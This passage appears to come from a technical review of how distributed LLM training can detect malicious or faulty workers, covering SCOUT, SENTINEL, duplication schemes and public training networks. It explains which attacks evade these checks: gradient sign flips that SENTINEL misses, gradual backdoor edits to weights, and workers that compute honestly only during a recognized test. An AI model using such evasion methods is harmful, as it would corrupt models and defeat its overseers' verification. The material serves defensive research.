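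Srivastava and colleagues kept two such runs identical. They calculated in 64-bit precision and rounded the results to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences. Occasionally a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU would round up and the other down, so the first machine records its choice and the second follows it. The method worked on three GPU types, but only with small models of 23 million and 117 million parameters.

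### Would the copy expose a hidden change to the weights?

A second copy of the weights might also help against backdoors like the one Gensyn describes, in which an attacker secretly edits the weights of a single stage. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has tested it.

Whether this check works depends on how stage 3 keeps its copy of stage 2's weights up to date. Lu and colleagues require the copies to stay identical but do not explain how. If stage 2 sends its new weights after each update, an attacker there can send weights that contain the backdoor. Stage 3 would then repeat the calculation with those weights, and its results would match stage 2's.

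Stage 3 could instead calculate the update itself. It has stage 2's input, which it received for the forward check, and it produces the activation gradient that goes back to stage 2. Together with the copied weights, these are enough to compute stage 2's parameter gradient.

If an attacker then edited the weights at stage 2, that stage's outputs would stop matching those of stage 3's copy, and the next batch would normally trigger an alarm. The attacker could instead run the correct weights throughout training and hand over edited ones at the end, but the owner could compare the delivered weights with the copy. The protection would be weaker if the check had to tolerate rounding differences, because a series of very small edits might pass.

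The same design might extend to tensor parallelism. For servers with several GPUs, Thorpe and colleagues copy all of one server's layers onto the GPUs of its neighbour. If a stage consisted of eight tensor-parallel GPUs, the eight GPUs of the next stage could jointly repeat its calculation, including the all-reduces. A false partial sum would then show up as a wrong output from the whole stage. However, a mismatch could come from any of the 16 GPUs, and two colluding GPUs in neighbouring stages might be enough to defeat the check.

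### The cost of doing everything twice

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more GPU memory and slows training, but they do not measure either. Counting matrix multiplications gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. For each weight matrix, ordinary training needs three multiplications of about equal size, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, where one computes the activation gradient and the other the parameter gradient.

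Repeating only the forward pass adds about a third to the computation. Checking activation gradients as well brings the increase to two thirds. The total doubles if each stage also independently updates its copy of its neighbour's weights, the step that would expose edited weights. The copy then needs its own optimizer state, which takes more memory.

Thorpe and colleagues measured the slowdown from similar duplication in Bamboo:

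| Work repeated in every iteration | BERT (language) | ResNet (images) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass only | 19.8% | 9.5% |
| Forward and backward pass | 71.5% | 64.2% |

Repeating the forward pass slowed training only slightly because much of the work fitted into idle time, although it raised GPU memory use by about half. Bamboo normally has only the overhead in the first row, because it can postpone the backward work until a machine disappears. A check for false values cannot postpone that work, because a false value goes unnoticed until another machine repeats the calculation. The second row is therefore a better estimate of the overhead of checking. Even that estimate may be too low for Lu and colleagues' design, in which each stage has to finish checking an activation before it can continue.

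Dolatabadi and colleagues give a higher overhead for repeating the work. They list a speed of 12,966 tokens per second for their monitoring system, which does not repeat any work, and 6,483 for what they describe as Lu and colleagues' method. The second figure is exactly half the first, and they introduce the comparison with the word "conceptually", so they appear to have calculated that figure rather than measured it.

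Their description also differs from the original design. In their example, 160 of 320 workers train the model while the other 160 only repeat the work. In Lu and colleagues' design, every stage trains its own layers and checks its neighbour's, so there is no separate group of checkers. Half speed is still a reasonable estimate if each stage repeats all of its neighbour's work, but a version that checked only activations would slow training much less.

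Dolatabadi and colleagues say duplication identifies malicious workers perfectly, without ever accusing an honest one. Lu and colleagues claim only to detect that an attack has taken place. Even with the central server, each alarm leaves both the malicious stage and one honest stage under suspicion.

Repeating only a sample of the work would take less compute. In IOTA, a public training network, validators rerun one sampled worker's computation at a time. Dolatabadi and colleagues object that some attacks can ruin training within a few iterations, possibly before a random check reaches the attacker.

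## Can copies be given the same input so that their results must match?

Data-parallel peers hold the same weights, so healthy peers send different gradients mainly because they process different data. If they all briefly process the same data, their results should match exactly, and even a one-bit difference reveals a fault. SCOUT, the fault-finding system that Wang described in August 2026, gives peers the same data for one layer at a time, between training steps.

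Ordinary data parallelism already allows one exact comparison, because the replicas' weights must stay identical. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes periodically computing a *hash* of each replica's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, and checking that the hashes match. This mainly catches defective GPUs. But a wrong gradient that enters the all-reduce changes every replica's weights equally, so the hashes still match. To find such an error, the replicas have to compare their results before the all-reduce combines them.

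### Replaying one layer

SCOUT gives each worker an address with six coordinates: its replica $d$, its FSDP shard $s$, its tensor-parallel slice $t$, its pipeline stage $p$, its context-parallel position $c$ and its set of experts $e$. The peers of worker $r$ are the workers that differ from it only in $d$:

$$G(r) = \{\,q : k_q = k_r \ \text{ for every coordinate } k \in \{s, t, p, c, e\}\,\}$$

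Wang's example has four replicas with two tensor-parallel workers each. The worker that holds slice $t$ in replica $d$ is numbered $2d + t$, so worker 5 holds slice 1 in replica 2. Its group is {1, 3, 5, 7}, the workers that hold slice 1 in replicas 0 to 3.

Under pure FSDP, $d$ has only one value, and SCOUT varies $s$ instead. This works because every worker gathers the complete layer before computing.

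To run a check, one worker in the group broadcasts an input captured during training, together with the state of its random-number generators, which determine what dropout sets to zero. The workers first compare hashes of what they received, so that a transmission error isn't mistaken for a calculation error. Each then runs the layer on copies of the data, using GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order. For the backward pass, the first worker also broadcasts an activation gradient, from which every worker computes the gradients of the input and the weights. The workers reduce each result to a 64-bit hash and exchange the hashes. They then restore their own random states, and training continues unaffected.

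The broadcast input must be identical for every copy, but it need not be correct. Only the replay has to be exactly repeatable, so training can remain nondeterministic.

### What a majority can establish

SCOUT treats a hash as the reference only if more than half of the group reports it. It then identifies every worker with a different hash. Each letter below stands for a different hash value.

| Workers in group | Hashes | Conclusion |
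|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None, because there is nothing to compare |
| 2 | A, B | At least one worker is wrong |
| 3 | A, A, B | The third worker is the outlier |
| 4 | A, A, B, C | Somebody is wrong, but no hash has a majority |
| 5 | A, A, A, B, C | The last two workers are outliers |

With two workers, engineers can only take both out of service. In the group of four, two workers agree and the others do not, but SCOUT still does not identify a faulty worker, because two of four is not a majority.

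A majority can also be wrong. If all the workers run the same faulty program, they will produce the same wrong result. Pure FSDP has a similar problem. If the only worker storing a weight has the wrong value, every peer gathers that value, replays the layer with it and gets a matching hash.

The optimizer check has the same difficulty. SCOUT repeats the update on a slice of about 65,000 parameters and compares the results across workers that own the same slice. The check stays off where only one worker owns the update. That worker could in principle broadcast its old weights and optimizer state, as the source does with a layer's input. Its peers could then verify the update's arithmetic, but not whether the old values were right.

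### What 0.3% buys

Wang estimates the cost by counting layers. In a model with $N$ similar layers, running one of them forward and backward takes about $1/N$ of a training step. Some defective GPUs fail only for numbers of a certain size, so SCOUT can repeat the replay with the input multiplied by 0.1 and by 10. With $V$ versions of the input every $I$ steps, the extra work is $V/N$ of a step for every $I$ steps of training:

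$$\text{overhead} \approx \frac{V}{IN} = \frac{3}{20 \times 50} = 0.3\%$$

This covers only the layer calculations. Broadcasting the input and checking the optimizer take extra time, and Wang did not measure the effect on the speed of a complete run.

Such a sparse check misses most errors. Suppose a GPU is equally likely to make an error in any layer calculation, whether in training or in a replay. With an overhead of 0.3%, the GPU does about 333 times as much work in training as in replays, so on average about 333 errors enter the training run before a replay catches one, however rare errors are.

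Real defects may be harder to catch than this calculation assumes. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPUs that had failed at ByteDance. Some gave a wrong result every time they repeated the work that had triggered an alarm, and others only about once in 100 million repeats. On two GPUs, adding detailed checks to the program lowered the error rate, probably because the checks changed the timing of the calculation. SCOUT replays layers within the live job to keep the heat and load realistic, but Wang excludes faults that do not recur during a replay.

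### Why experts need many replays

In a dense model, where every token passes through all the weights, the replayed layer always receives inputs of the same shape. In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of tokens the router sends to each expert varies from batch to batch. This count affects how the GPU divides a multiplication into blocks and which sequence of operations it uses for each block. A defect that affects only one of these sequences may appear at some token counts and not others, and there can be thousands of possible counts.

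Before training starts, SCOUT therefore records how often each input shape uses each sequence of operations. One shape can stand in for another if both use the same GPU program and scheduling, and the first uses every sequence at least as often. A shape with counts (10, 1) can stand in for one with (6, 1), but not for one with (6, 2). This reduced 3,457 shapes to 16 in one test, and 2,048 to 48 in another where one GPU program handled 16 experts.

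If one of those 48 shapes is checked every 20 steps, a full round takes 960 steps. SCOUT requires two clean rounds, or 1,920 steps here, before a saved copy of a mixture-of-experts model counts as safe to restart from. Even this covers only cases where all the experts in a group receive the same number of tokens, as they did in the tests, while real routers distribute tokens unevenly.

### Results on 16 GPUs

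Wang tested SCOUT on two servers with eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs each. The main experiments trained a Transformer with only three blocks, and Wang used software to create all the faults.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong weights, gradients or replay output on one worker | Correct worker named in 3 of 3 tests |
| Altered outputs or parameters during replay, 64 of them nearly invisible | Correct worker named in 344 of 344 cases |
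| No fault | No alarm in 30 of 30 runs |
| Wrong expert weights on one worker, with two input shapes | Correct worker named for both shapes |
| Altered operations inside an expert's multiplication | All 5,960 changed an output or gradient; lasting faults traced to the correct worker on 8 and 16 GPUs |
| One worker computing slowly | Correct worker named in 3 of 3 tests |
| A slow tensor-parallel exchange | Narrowed to two workers |
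| Frozen program, mismatched communication or late data | 150 of 150 launches passed |

SCOUT detected every fault in these tests, but it only partly located the slow exchange because both workers in the tensor-parallel pair had to wait for it. All 5,960 altered operations left a visible trace, but that doesn't mean SCOUT identified the responsible worker each time.

The 344 numerical faults existed only during the replay, so they were always present when SCOUT checked for them. The result is good evidence that the hashing and majority rule work, but it doesn't measure how often a real defect would cause an error during a check. Ma and colleagues warn that simulated faults may differ from those in production, and three of their 15 defective servers produced no errors in their block-level test. The 30 clean runs are encouraging but few. If SCOUT raised a false alarm in 3% of runs, there would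 still be a 40% chance of 30 clean runs in a row.

The three tests in the first row used ordinary data parallelism, FSDP and a hybrid of the two, none of which splits a layer's matrices between workers. With tensor parallelism, an all-reduce inside the replayed layer would spread one worker's wrong partial sum to its whole group. If SCOUT compared only the layer's final output, every peer group would contain an outlier from the same replica. The comparison would usually identify the faulty server, but not the faulty GPU. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing partial results before the workers combined them.

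### Evidence from production

Zheng and colleagues used the same principle on a much larger scale. When a run crashes or its loss jumps, their system, SDCHunter, divides the replicas into two halves and has both repeat fewer than 100 training steps with identical data. It then compares hashes of the values passed between pipeline stages. If the hashes differ and no majority exists, SDCHunter runs another copy on spare machines to break the tie. It has found 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance, where standard stress tests had missed more than 60% of defective devices.

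SDCHunter repeats the actual training work, so training must be deterministic from the start. Zheng and colleagues report that making it deterministic changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, though their engineers had to rewrite some GPU programs and keep communication in a fixed order. Unlike SCOUT, SDCHunter starts only after something looks wrong. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents that its own system, AEGIS, found in 35 million GPU-hours. Only three caused a visible training failure, so SDCHunter would not have started for most of them.

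AEGIS can check the original calculation without a second worker. To save memory, many training programs discard activations after the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. AEGIS stores a fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the second. Checks of this kind found 12 of the 18 incidents. They work on a single GPU because the defects were intermittent. When Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on one faulty GPU, only one run went wrong. The checks would miss an error that a GPU made identically both times.

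### A worker that recognizes the test

Wang states that SCOUT's majority rule is not a Byzantine agreement protocol. Fault localization relies on the worker being about as likely to fail in the test as in training, and on it reporting the result it actually computed. Both assumptions fit a broken chip reasonably well, but Byzantine security has to hold even when neither is true.

A malicious worker could easily recognize a replay from the broadcast that starts it, compute that layer correctly, and then send false activations during the next 20 steps. It could also skip the calculation and report a hash from an accomplice, since nobody asks for the result itself. If the malicious worker were the source, it could broadcast an input of zeros, which might hide a defective peer's errors.

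False hashes can also do damage. SCOUT returns to an earlier saved copy of the model when it confirms a numerical fault, and a malicious worker could trigger this by reporting a wrong hash. The worker would expose itself if its group had an honest majority. In a group of two, both the malicious worker and the honest one would be taken out of service.

Repeating the work that changes the model closes the first loophole, because a worker can no longer behave honestly only when tested. *ByzShield* (2020) does this in data-parallel training by taking a majority vote on every gradient, then the coordinate-wise median of the winning gradients. In one example, six workers process four batches, with three workers on each batch. A false gradient wins only if at least two of those three are Byzantine. This takes three times the computation. Applied to Llama 3 405B, the scheme would need three replicas,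 or 384 GPUs, to process each batch.

### Commit first, check later

A defence that needs less computation would check a random sample of the original work. Gorbunov and colleagues do this for workers that hold a full model. The workers sign their messages and publish hashes of their gradients before combining them. They then jointly draw random numbers, by a method that no participant can predict or control, to decide whose gradient to recompute. A worker therefore learns that it will be checked only after it can no longer change its answer.

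Peer groups could probably use the same order of events, although this is an inference and not a tested design. During training, every worker would publish hashes of the values it received and sent, including its partial sums before each all-reduce. After the draw, the selected worker would hand over its input, and a peer with the same weights would repeat the calculation. Sender and receiver would both publish a hash of each activation, so neither could later change the value without causing a mismatch.

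Such a check would not need a whole replica to reproduce the activations from the training data. It would also protect honest workers that receive false values, because their calculations would be correct for the input they were given and the blame would stay with whoever produced that input. But the workers would have to keep their inputs until the draw and train deterministically throughout. The check would also need cryptographic hashes instead of SCOUT's fast 64-bit ones, so that nobody could feasibly construct two inputs with the same hash.

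If two workers then disagreed, resolving the dispute would not require a majority. *Verde* describes a protocol for two or more providers that each run the same training program and commit to their intermediate results. A referee finds the first training step on which they differ, then the first differing operation within that step, and repeats only that operation. The referee accepts the correct result if at least one provider is honest. A trusted referee could resolve a dispute between two peers in a similar way, whereas SCOUT would have to suspect both.

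An attacker that cheats rarely still has a good chance of escaping random checks. If each of a worker's steps is checked with probability $q$, an attacker that cheats on $k$ steps escapes with probability $(1-q)^k$. With $q = 1\%$, it has a 37% chance of escaping after 100 false steps and 95% after five. Five false steps may be enough for the fast-acting attacks that Dolatabadi and colleagues describe.

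## Can statistics stand in for a second copy?

Repeating every calculation takes a lot of compute, and repeating only a sample gives an attacker time to do damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL to inspect everything the workers send without repeating any of their work. It compares each activation and activation gradient with a running average of earlier values from the same stage, and flags workers whose values look abnormal. The method protects training only if harmful values also look abnormal.

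### A running average as the reference

SENTINEL places a trusted machine, a *verifier node*, between each pair of neighbouring stages, and all their traffic passes through it. The verifier holds none of the model's weights and can run on an ordinary processor. For each stage $s$, it keeps an *exponential moving average* of the activations:

$$m_t^{(s)} = \beta\, m_{t-1}^{(s)} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d} h_t^{(s,r)}$$

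Here $h_t^{(s,r)}$ is the activation that worker $r$ sends at step $t$, and $d$ is the number of copies of the stage. With $\beta = 0.9$, the newest step gets a tenth of the weight in the average, and older steps get progressively less. The verifier keeps a second average for activation gradients, with $\beta = 0.8$.

The average does not predict what a worker should send. Each copy of the stage processes different text, so averaging cancels much of what is specific to a text and leaves what the stage's outputs have in common. Even an honest activation lies some distance from the average. The verifier checks whether that distance is normal, using four measures:

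- The *mean absolute difference* averages the gap between the two vectors over all coordinates.
- The *normalized Euclidean distance* rescales both vectors to the same mean and spread, then averages the squared gaps.
- The *sign flip ratio* is the share of coordinates in which the two vectors have opposite signs.
- The *sliced Wasserstein distance* projects the values onto random directions and measures how far one set of projections would have to move to match the other.

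To decide what is normal, the verifier keeps the distances it accepted over the last 100 steps. Let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be their quartiles, so that $q_2$ is the median. The verifier flags a worker if its distance $\Gamma$ satisfies

$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1)$$

for any of the four measures. This is a standard rule for outliers, usually with $k = 1.5$. SENTINEL adjusts $k$ until the rule would flag only a chosen small share of the accepted distances, for example 1%. Since the rule has a lower limit as well as an upper one, a worker can also look suspicious by staying too close to the average.

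The verifier counts each worker's violations and bans the worker at the fifth. It subtracts one from the count after 100 clean steps. If a deviation is more than 100 times the threshold, the verifier bans the worker immediately.

### One false activation, step by step

Suppose an activation has only four numbers and the running average for stage 5 is (2, −1, 4, 1). The recent mean absolute differences have quartiles of 0.18, 0.22 and 0.26. With $k = 1.5$, the verifier accepts differences less than 0.12 from the median, so between 0.10 and 0.34.

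An honest worker that sends (2.2, −0.9, 3.7, 1.2) has a distance of 0.2 and passes. If an attacker computes the same activation but flips every sign, sending (−2.2, 0.9, −3.7, −1.2), the distance rises to 4.0 and the sign flip ratio rises from 0 to 1.

1. The verifier flags the attacker and leaves the false activation out of the running average. The deviation is about 32 times the limit, which counts as one violation but does not justify an immediate ban.
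2. The verifier still passes the false activation to stage 6, so that no worker notices a change. It warns the later verifiers, which then do not blame honest workers in that replica for abnormal results.
3. In the backward pass, the verifiers replace that replica's activation gradients with the running average of gradients.
4. If the attacker does this five times, the verifier bans it.

The third step limits the damage but doesn't fully undo it. The workers after stage 5 have already computed with the false activation, and their parameter gradients depend on both that activation and the substituted gradient. Their contributions are still partly wrong, although the other replicas dilute them.

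If the verifiers flag more than half of a stage's workers at once, they treat this as a change in the data or model that affects every worker, drop the flags and let the average adapt. This avoids mass bans during a natural shift, but it would also let attackers escape a ban if they acted together and made up more than half of the stage.

### What SENTINEL detected

The main experiment used the 0.6-billion-parameter run whose undefended losses appeared earlier, with two malicious workers among the eight at each attackable stage. *Precision* is the share of accused workers that really were malicious, and *recall* is the share of malicious workers that SENTINEL caught. The *F1 score* combines them:

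$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table gives a selection of results on the C4 dataset. Without an attack, the validation loss was 3.819.

| Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 | Loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: zeros | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.809 |
| Activations: all signs flipped | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.824 |
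| Activations: from 100 steps earlier | 88.9% | 100% | 94.1% | 3.841 |
| Activations: added noise | 84.6% | 91.7% | 88.0% | 3.830 |
| Gradients: random numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.818 |
| Gradients: disguised noise | 100% | 79.2% | 88.4% | 3.943 |
| Gradients: all signs flipped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.893 |
| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.990 |
| Gradients: 10% of signs flipped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.982 |
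| Gradients: 30% of signs flipped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.944 |

SENTINEL detected all twelve attacks on activations with an F1 score of at least 88%, and the final loss stayed within about 0.02 of normal. Most bans came after six or seven steps, soon after the fifth violation. One step was enough against the crudest attacks on gradients, such as random numbers.

Dolatabadi and colleagues then made three of the eight workers at each attackable stage malicious and gave each attacker a random method. They also tried larger models, mixture-of-experts models and longer training:

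| Run | Precision | Recall | F1 | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, C4 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| 0.6B, FineWeb | 81.8% | 92.3% | 86.7% | 3.827 | 3.840 |
| 0.6B, OpenWebText | 91.9% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 3.784 | 3.778 |
| 4B, FineWeb | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |
| 0.4B Llama 4 type, mixture of experts | 73.5% | 92.3% | 81.8% | 3.617 | 3.628 |
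| 1B DeepSeek-V3 type, mixture of experts | 94.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
| 0.6B, C4, six times as many steps | 76.0% | 86.4% | 80.9% | 3.357 | 3.347 |

The attacks on the 4B and mixture-of-experts models targeted only activations. In the long training run, half the workers at each attackable stage were malicious, but only one attacked at a time.

These losses are close to normal, even though SENTINEL missed almost a third of the attackers in the 4B run. That run lasted 5,000 steps, about half a billion tokens, which is very short for a model of its size. The long 0.6B run is better evidence that the method stays stable. A similar long run with a smaller GPT-2-type model was less reassuring: its loss on C4 was 3.747, compared with 3.650 without attacks.

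Coordinated attacks were harder to handle. In a test with disguised noise, SENTINEL remained effective when up to 60% of the attackers acted together. Above 60%, it flagged many more honest workers.

### An attacker who knows the method

In one test, the attackers knew how SENTINEL works. They kept their own running average, took a value from it that was 11 or 22 steps old, pushed that value towards a fixed target and added a little noise. Without verification, the attack raised the loss to about 7.78. SENTINEL caught every attacker without accusing an honest worker, and the loss stayed normal.

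This is encouraging, but the test covers only one adaptive strategy, and a destructive one, because an attacker that sends something close to an average discards nearly all the information about the text. What it sends may also be unusually close to the verifier's average, which the two-sided rule can detect. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not test an attacker that searched for the most harmful change within the limits. An informed attacker would not need to search, because SENTINEL completely misses one of the attacks in the main experiment.

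### Why flipped gradients get through

On C4 and FineWeb, SENTINEL caught none of the attackers that flipped gradient signs. On OpenWebText, it caught a few. When attackers flipped 1% of the signs, recall was 16.7% and precision was 12.1%, which corresponds to banning four of 24 attackers along with 29 honest workers. The bans took about 1,500 steps on average.

A likely explanation is that activation gradients from different texts point in many directions and largely cancel, leaving a running average close to zero. For any coordinate $g_i$ of the gradient,

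$$|-g_i - 0| = |g_i - 0|$$

so flipping a sign does not change the distance from zero. The sign flip ratio doesn't help either, because the signs of an average near zero are mostly noise, and about half of an honest gradient's signs will disagree with them anyway. Activations probably have a more stable average, which would explain why SENTINEL detects the same attack on them.

SENTINEL showed other weaknesses in larger runs. In a 1.2B model with eight stages and eight copies of each, its F1 score was zero when attackers added noise to either activations or gradients. With 256 workers and the 0.6B model, it caught only 25.6% of the workers that added noise to activations. It caught no such workers in a separate test that compressed the traffic between stages, as training over the internet requires.

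On the 1.2B model, SENTINEL caught every worker that sent old activations, but its precision was only 37.5%. Three of the eight workers at each attackable stage were malicious, which is also 37.5%, so accusing everyone at those stages would have given the same score. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that this case needs fewer false alarms and say they did little tuning for the larger setup.

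### Do missed attacks matter?

Dolatabadi and colleagues reply that the attacks SENTINEL misses have a negligible effect on training. They plot F1 against loss for more than 75 attack setups and find that SENTINEL catches strong attacks more often than weak ones. The main experiment does show this pattern, since SENTINEL detected every attack that pushed the undefended loss above 4.3, and none of the attacks it missed made training diverge.

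"Negligible" understates the damage. Flipping 1% of gradient signs raised the loss from 3.819 to 3.990, which takes perplexity from about 46 to 54. For comparison, the standard deviation of the loss across five random seeds was at most 0.008 for two other attacks. The undetected attack also raised the loss by more than the reduction of about 0.10 gained on the same dataset by moving from the 0.6B to the 1.2B model. The loss was about the same without SENTINEL, at 3.982.

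Some missed attacks did less harm. In the 1.2B model, noise added to activations raised the loss from 3.723 to 3.738, and noise added to gradients raised it to 3.805. SENTINEL is therefore good at preventing collapse, but an attacker who only wants to make the model somewhat worse can still succeed.

### The copies are still there

SENTINEL still depends on data-parallel copies, although they do not need to process the same data. The running average combines values from all workers at a stage, and the method assumes that fewer than half of them are malicious. If a stage had only one worker, the average would contain only that worker's past outputs, and a malicious worker could gradually shift it.

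Detection also relies heavily on past values. When Dolatabadi and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, which reduces the reference to the average of a single step, recall stayed at 100%, but precision fell to 23% and the loss rose to 6.248. About a quarter of the workers were malicious, so flagging every worker would have been roughly as precise. They write that the attackers sent old activations, but the scores for normal SENTINEL match those for old gradients in the main experiment, so it is unclear which attack they used.

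A short memory is enough to fix most of this. With $\beta = 0.6$, precision was 94.7%, and with $\beta = 0.99$ it was 90.0%. If the noise in successive steps is independent, a running average is as steady as an ordinary average over

$$\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}$$

steps, which is 4 for $\beta = 0.6$ and 19 for $\beta = 0.9$. A single step gives the verifier only eight noisy values to average.

The choice of distance measure matters too. Against mixed attacks, the mean absolute difference alone kept the loss to 3.883, compared with 3.831 for all four measures together. Each of the other three failed on its own, with losses between 6.3 and 10.3.

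### Whom the owner has to trust

The verifier can distinguish good values from bad only after it has processed enough good ones, so SENTINEL begins with a warm-up in which every worker is honest. Precision was poor when verification started before about step 1,000.

Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that the owner of a run could do the warm-up on one complete pipeline of its own. In their example, the owner trains a 40-layer model on 40 machines and later admits 280 volunteers, who form seven more replicas. This is practical for an organization that can afford a full replica, but not for one that needs volunteers from the start. The verifiers would also have only one copy of each stage to learn from during the warm-up, whereas the experiments used eight.

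The owner must also run the first stage and the last two, because whoever controls them could falsify the data or the loss directly. And it must run the verifiers, which handle every activation and gradient. For a 4B model, Dolatabadi and colleagues put the cost of each verifier at about 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a GPU worker.

These figures are based on running verification on *trainers*, the machines that route data between workers in SWARM, a decentralized training system. In a test on 128 separate cloud machines, 32 trainers each kept their own running averages and shared only their violation counts. With three malicious workers out of eight at the attackable stages, training did not diverge and SENTINEL flagged no honest workers. It caught 75% of the attackers when the test included only gradient attacks and 66.7% when it also included activation attacks.

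Because SWARM routes data randomly, an undetected attacker eventually handles data from every trainer and can corrupt all their averages. The trainers may then accuse every honest worker at the attacker's stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

Trusted trainers are also a central point, which designers of a decentralized network may want to remove. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, the company's September 2026 training run replaced central trainers with direct routing between workers. In such a system, SENTINEL's verifiers would have to run somewhere else.

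### When does random assignment keep an honest majority?

The owner cannot know in advance which workers are malicious, but it can assign workers to stages at random. The honest-majority bound of Dolatabadi and colleagues, applied earlier to Llama 3, gives the number of malicious workers that this tolerates. For the grid in the main experiment, with $d = 8$ copies of each of $p = 16$ stages, and a failure probability of $\epsilon = 0.05$, it is

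$$\frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}} = 64 - 16\sqrt{4 \ln 320} \approx -12.8$$

A negative bound gives no guarantee, even against a single attacker. At this $p$ and $\epsilon$, the bound becomes positive only once each stage has 12 copies, and it then tolerates one malicious worker among 192.

It becomes useful with many more copies. For $d = 128$, $p = 16$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$,

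$$1{,}024 - 16\sqrt{64 \ln 1{,}600} \approx 1{,}024 - 347.7 = 676.3$$

so it allows 676 malicious workers out of 2,048, or 33%.

The bound is conservative, and a direct binomial calculation is more informative for the small grid. All 16 stages keep an honest majority about 95% of the time if each worker is malicious with probability 11/128, but only 14% of the time if that probability is 1/4. The main experiment avoided this problem by placing exactly two malicious workers at each attackable stage. In a real network of this size, some stages would probably have four or more.

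### What the convergence theorem leaves open

Dolatabadi and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that undetected attacks do limited harm. In words, if attackers are a minority at every stage and the detection threshold is fixed, training approaches a region where the gradient is small. The size of that region grows with the threshold. The proof limits the error that undetected workers at stage $s$ can add to the parameter gradient to

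$$\zeta = \gamma_s\, G_s\, \frac{\tau}{L_\Omega(1+\gamma_s)}$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold, $\gamma_s$ the malicious share of the stage, and $G_s$ the most that the stage and those after it can amplify an error. $L_\Omega$ is the most that the measured distance can change for each unit of change in the activation.

Because $L_\Omega$ is an upper limit on how strongly the distance responds to a change, it shows that a sufficiently small change will go undetected. The theorem requires the converse, that any undetected change must be small, and this does not follow.

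Sign flips provide a counterexample. Suppose the running average is (0, 0), the correct gradient is (1, −1), and the flipped gradient is (−1, 1). Both gradients have a mean absolute difference of 1 from the average, but they are $2\sqrt{2}$ apart, twice the length of either. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the missed sign flips did limited damage in the experiments.

The proof also differs from the experiments by assuming a simpler optimizer and a fixed threshold instead of an adaptive one. It doesn't cover workers that send false parameter gradients when the copies combine them.

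### Krum and Bulyan alongside SENTINEL

SENTINEL does not inspect parameter gradients. To test it combined with robust aggregation, Dolatabadi and colleagues replaced ordinary averaging with Krum or with Bulyan, a stricter rule built on Krum, and repeated the mixed attacks on FineWeb. SENTINEL had reached an F1 of 86.7% and a loss of 3.827 with ordinary averaging. It reached 86.6% and 3.873 with Krum, and 82.9% and 3.883 with Bulyan.

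The experiment shows that the defences can run together without much interference, but not that they protect against both kinds of attack, because the attackers falsified only activations and activation gradients. Testing the combination would require some workers to compute everything correctly for the next stage and then submit false parameter gradients. The slightly higher losses are unsurprising, since Krum uses only one of the eight gradients and so discards the other replicas' data.

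### Attacks that leave the statistics normal

None of the tests included a backdoor, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats their method does not address. Ersoy and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding a tenth of a prepared weight change every 25 training steps until the whole change was in place. A running average with $\beta = 0.9$ loses about 90% of its old content in 22 steps, so it would have time to adapt between additions. Each stage in their experiment had only one worker, so the average would have come entirely from the attacker's own outputs.

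With several honest copies, a verifier might notice that one worker's activations differed from the rest. But the backdoor has little effect on ordinary text, so the difference might be smaller than the normal variation between batches, and nobody has tested whether a verifier could detect it.

Gensyn goes further and warns that learning-based verification "may not provide any security" against such an attack, because the attack leaves training metrics and task performance intact. SENTINEL instead examines the values inside the model, which might reveal more than those metrics, but it too can detect only departures from normal behaviour.

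## How do public training networks check workers that hold only part of a model?

Public training networks train models over the internet on hardware from many participants. Most of them avoid having to check split models by giving every participant a complete copy, as INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters), Psyche Consilience (40 billion) and Covenant-72B (72 billion) do. This approach keeps participants' contributions comparable but makes joining expensive. Macrocosmos and Pluralis Research instead split the model so that a participant can join with a single GPU.

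### A complete model for every participant

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes a run on up to 14 servers with eight H100 GPUs each. Each server used FSDP to divide the training state among its own GPUs, but the servers exchanged updates for the whole model. If a server sent no signal for six seconds, the others continued without it. This handles crashes, but not a server that stays connected and sends false updates.

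According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience admitted only approved participants. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which introduces the Psyche network, describes a plan to start with a permissioned test network and open it later. The Covenant-72B training run let anyone with the hardware join, so it needed a way to reject bad contributions.

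Each Covenant participant trains its copy for 30 steps and submits the total change in its weights, the *pseudo-gradient*. A validator applies this change to the model and measures whether the loss falls. If $\theta$ is the current set of weights and $\Delta_r$ the pseudo-gradient from participant $r$, the score is essentially

$$L(\theta) - L(\theta - \Delta_r)$$

on a small batch of data. The validator calculates this for the data it assigned to the participant and for other data. A participant whose update helps more on the other data gets a negative score, because it may have copied somebody else's work. The software also rescales the updates relative to their median size, so that a single huge one cannot dominate the average. On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round and 17 contributed to the model.

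The validator can run this test without repeating the participant's training, but it needs the complete model. It would have to hold all the other stages to test an update from one pipeline stage this way. The test would also miss a backdoor that leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged.

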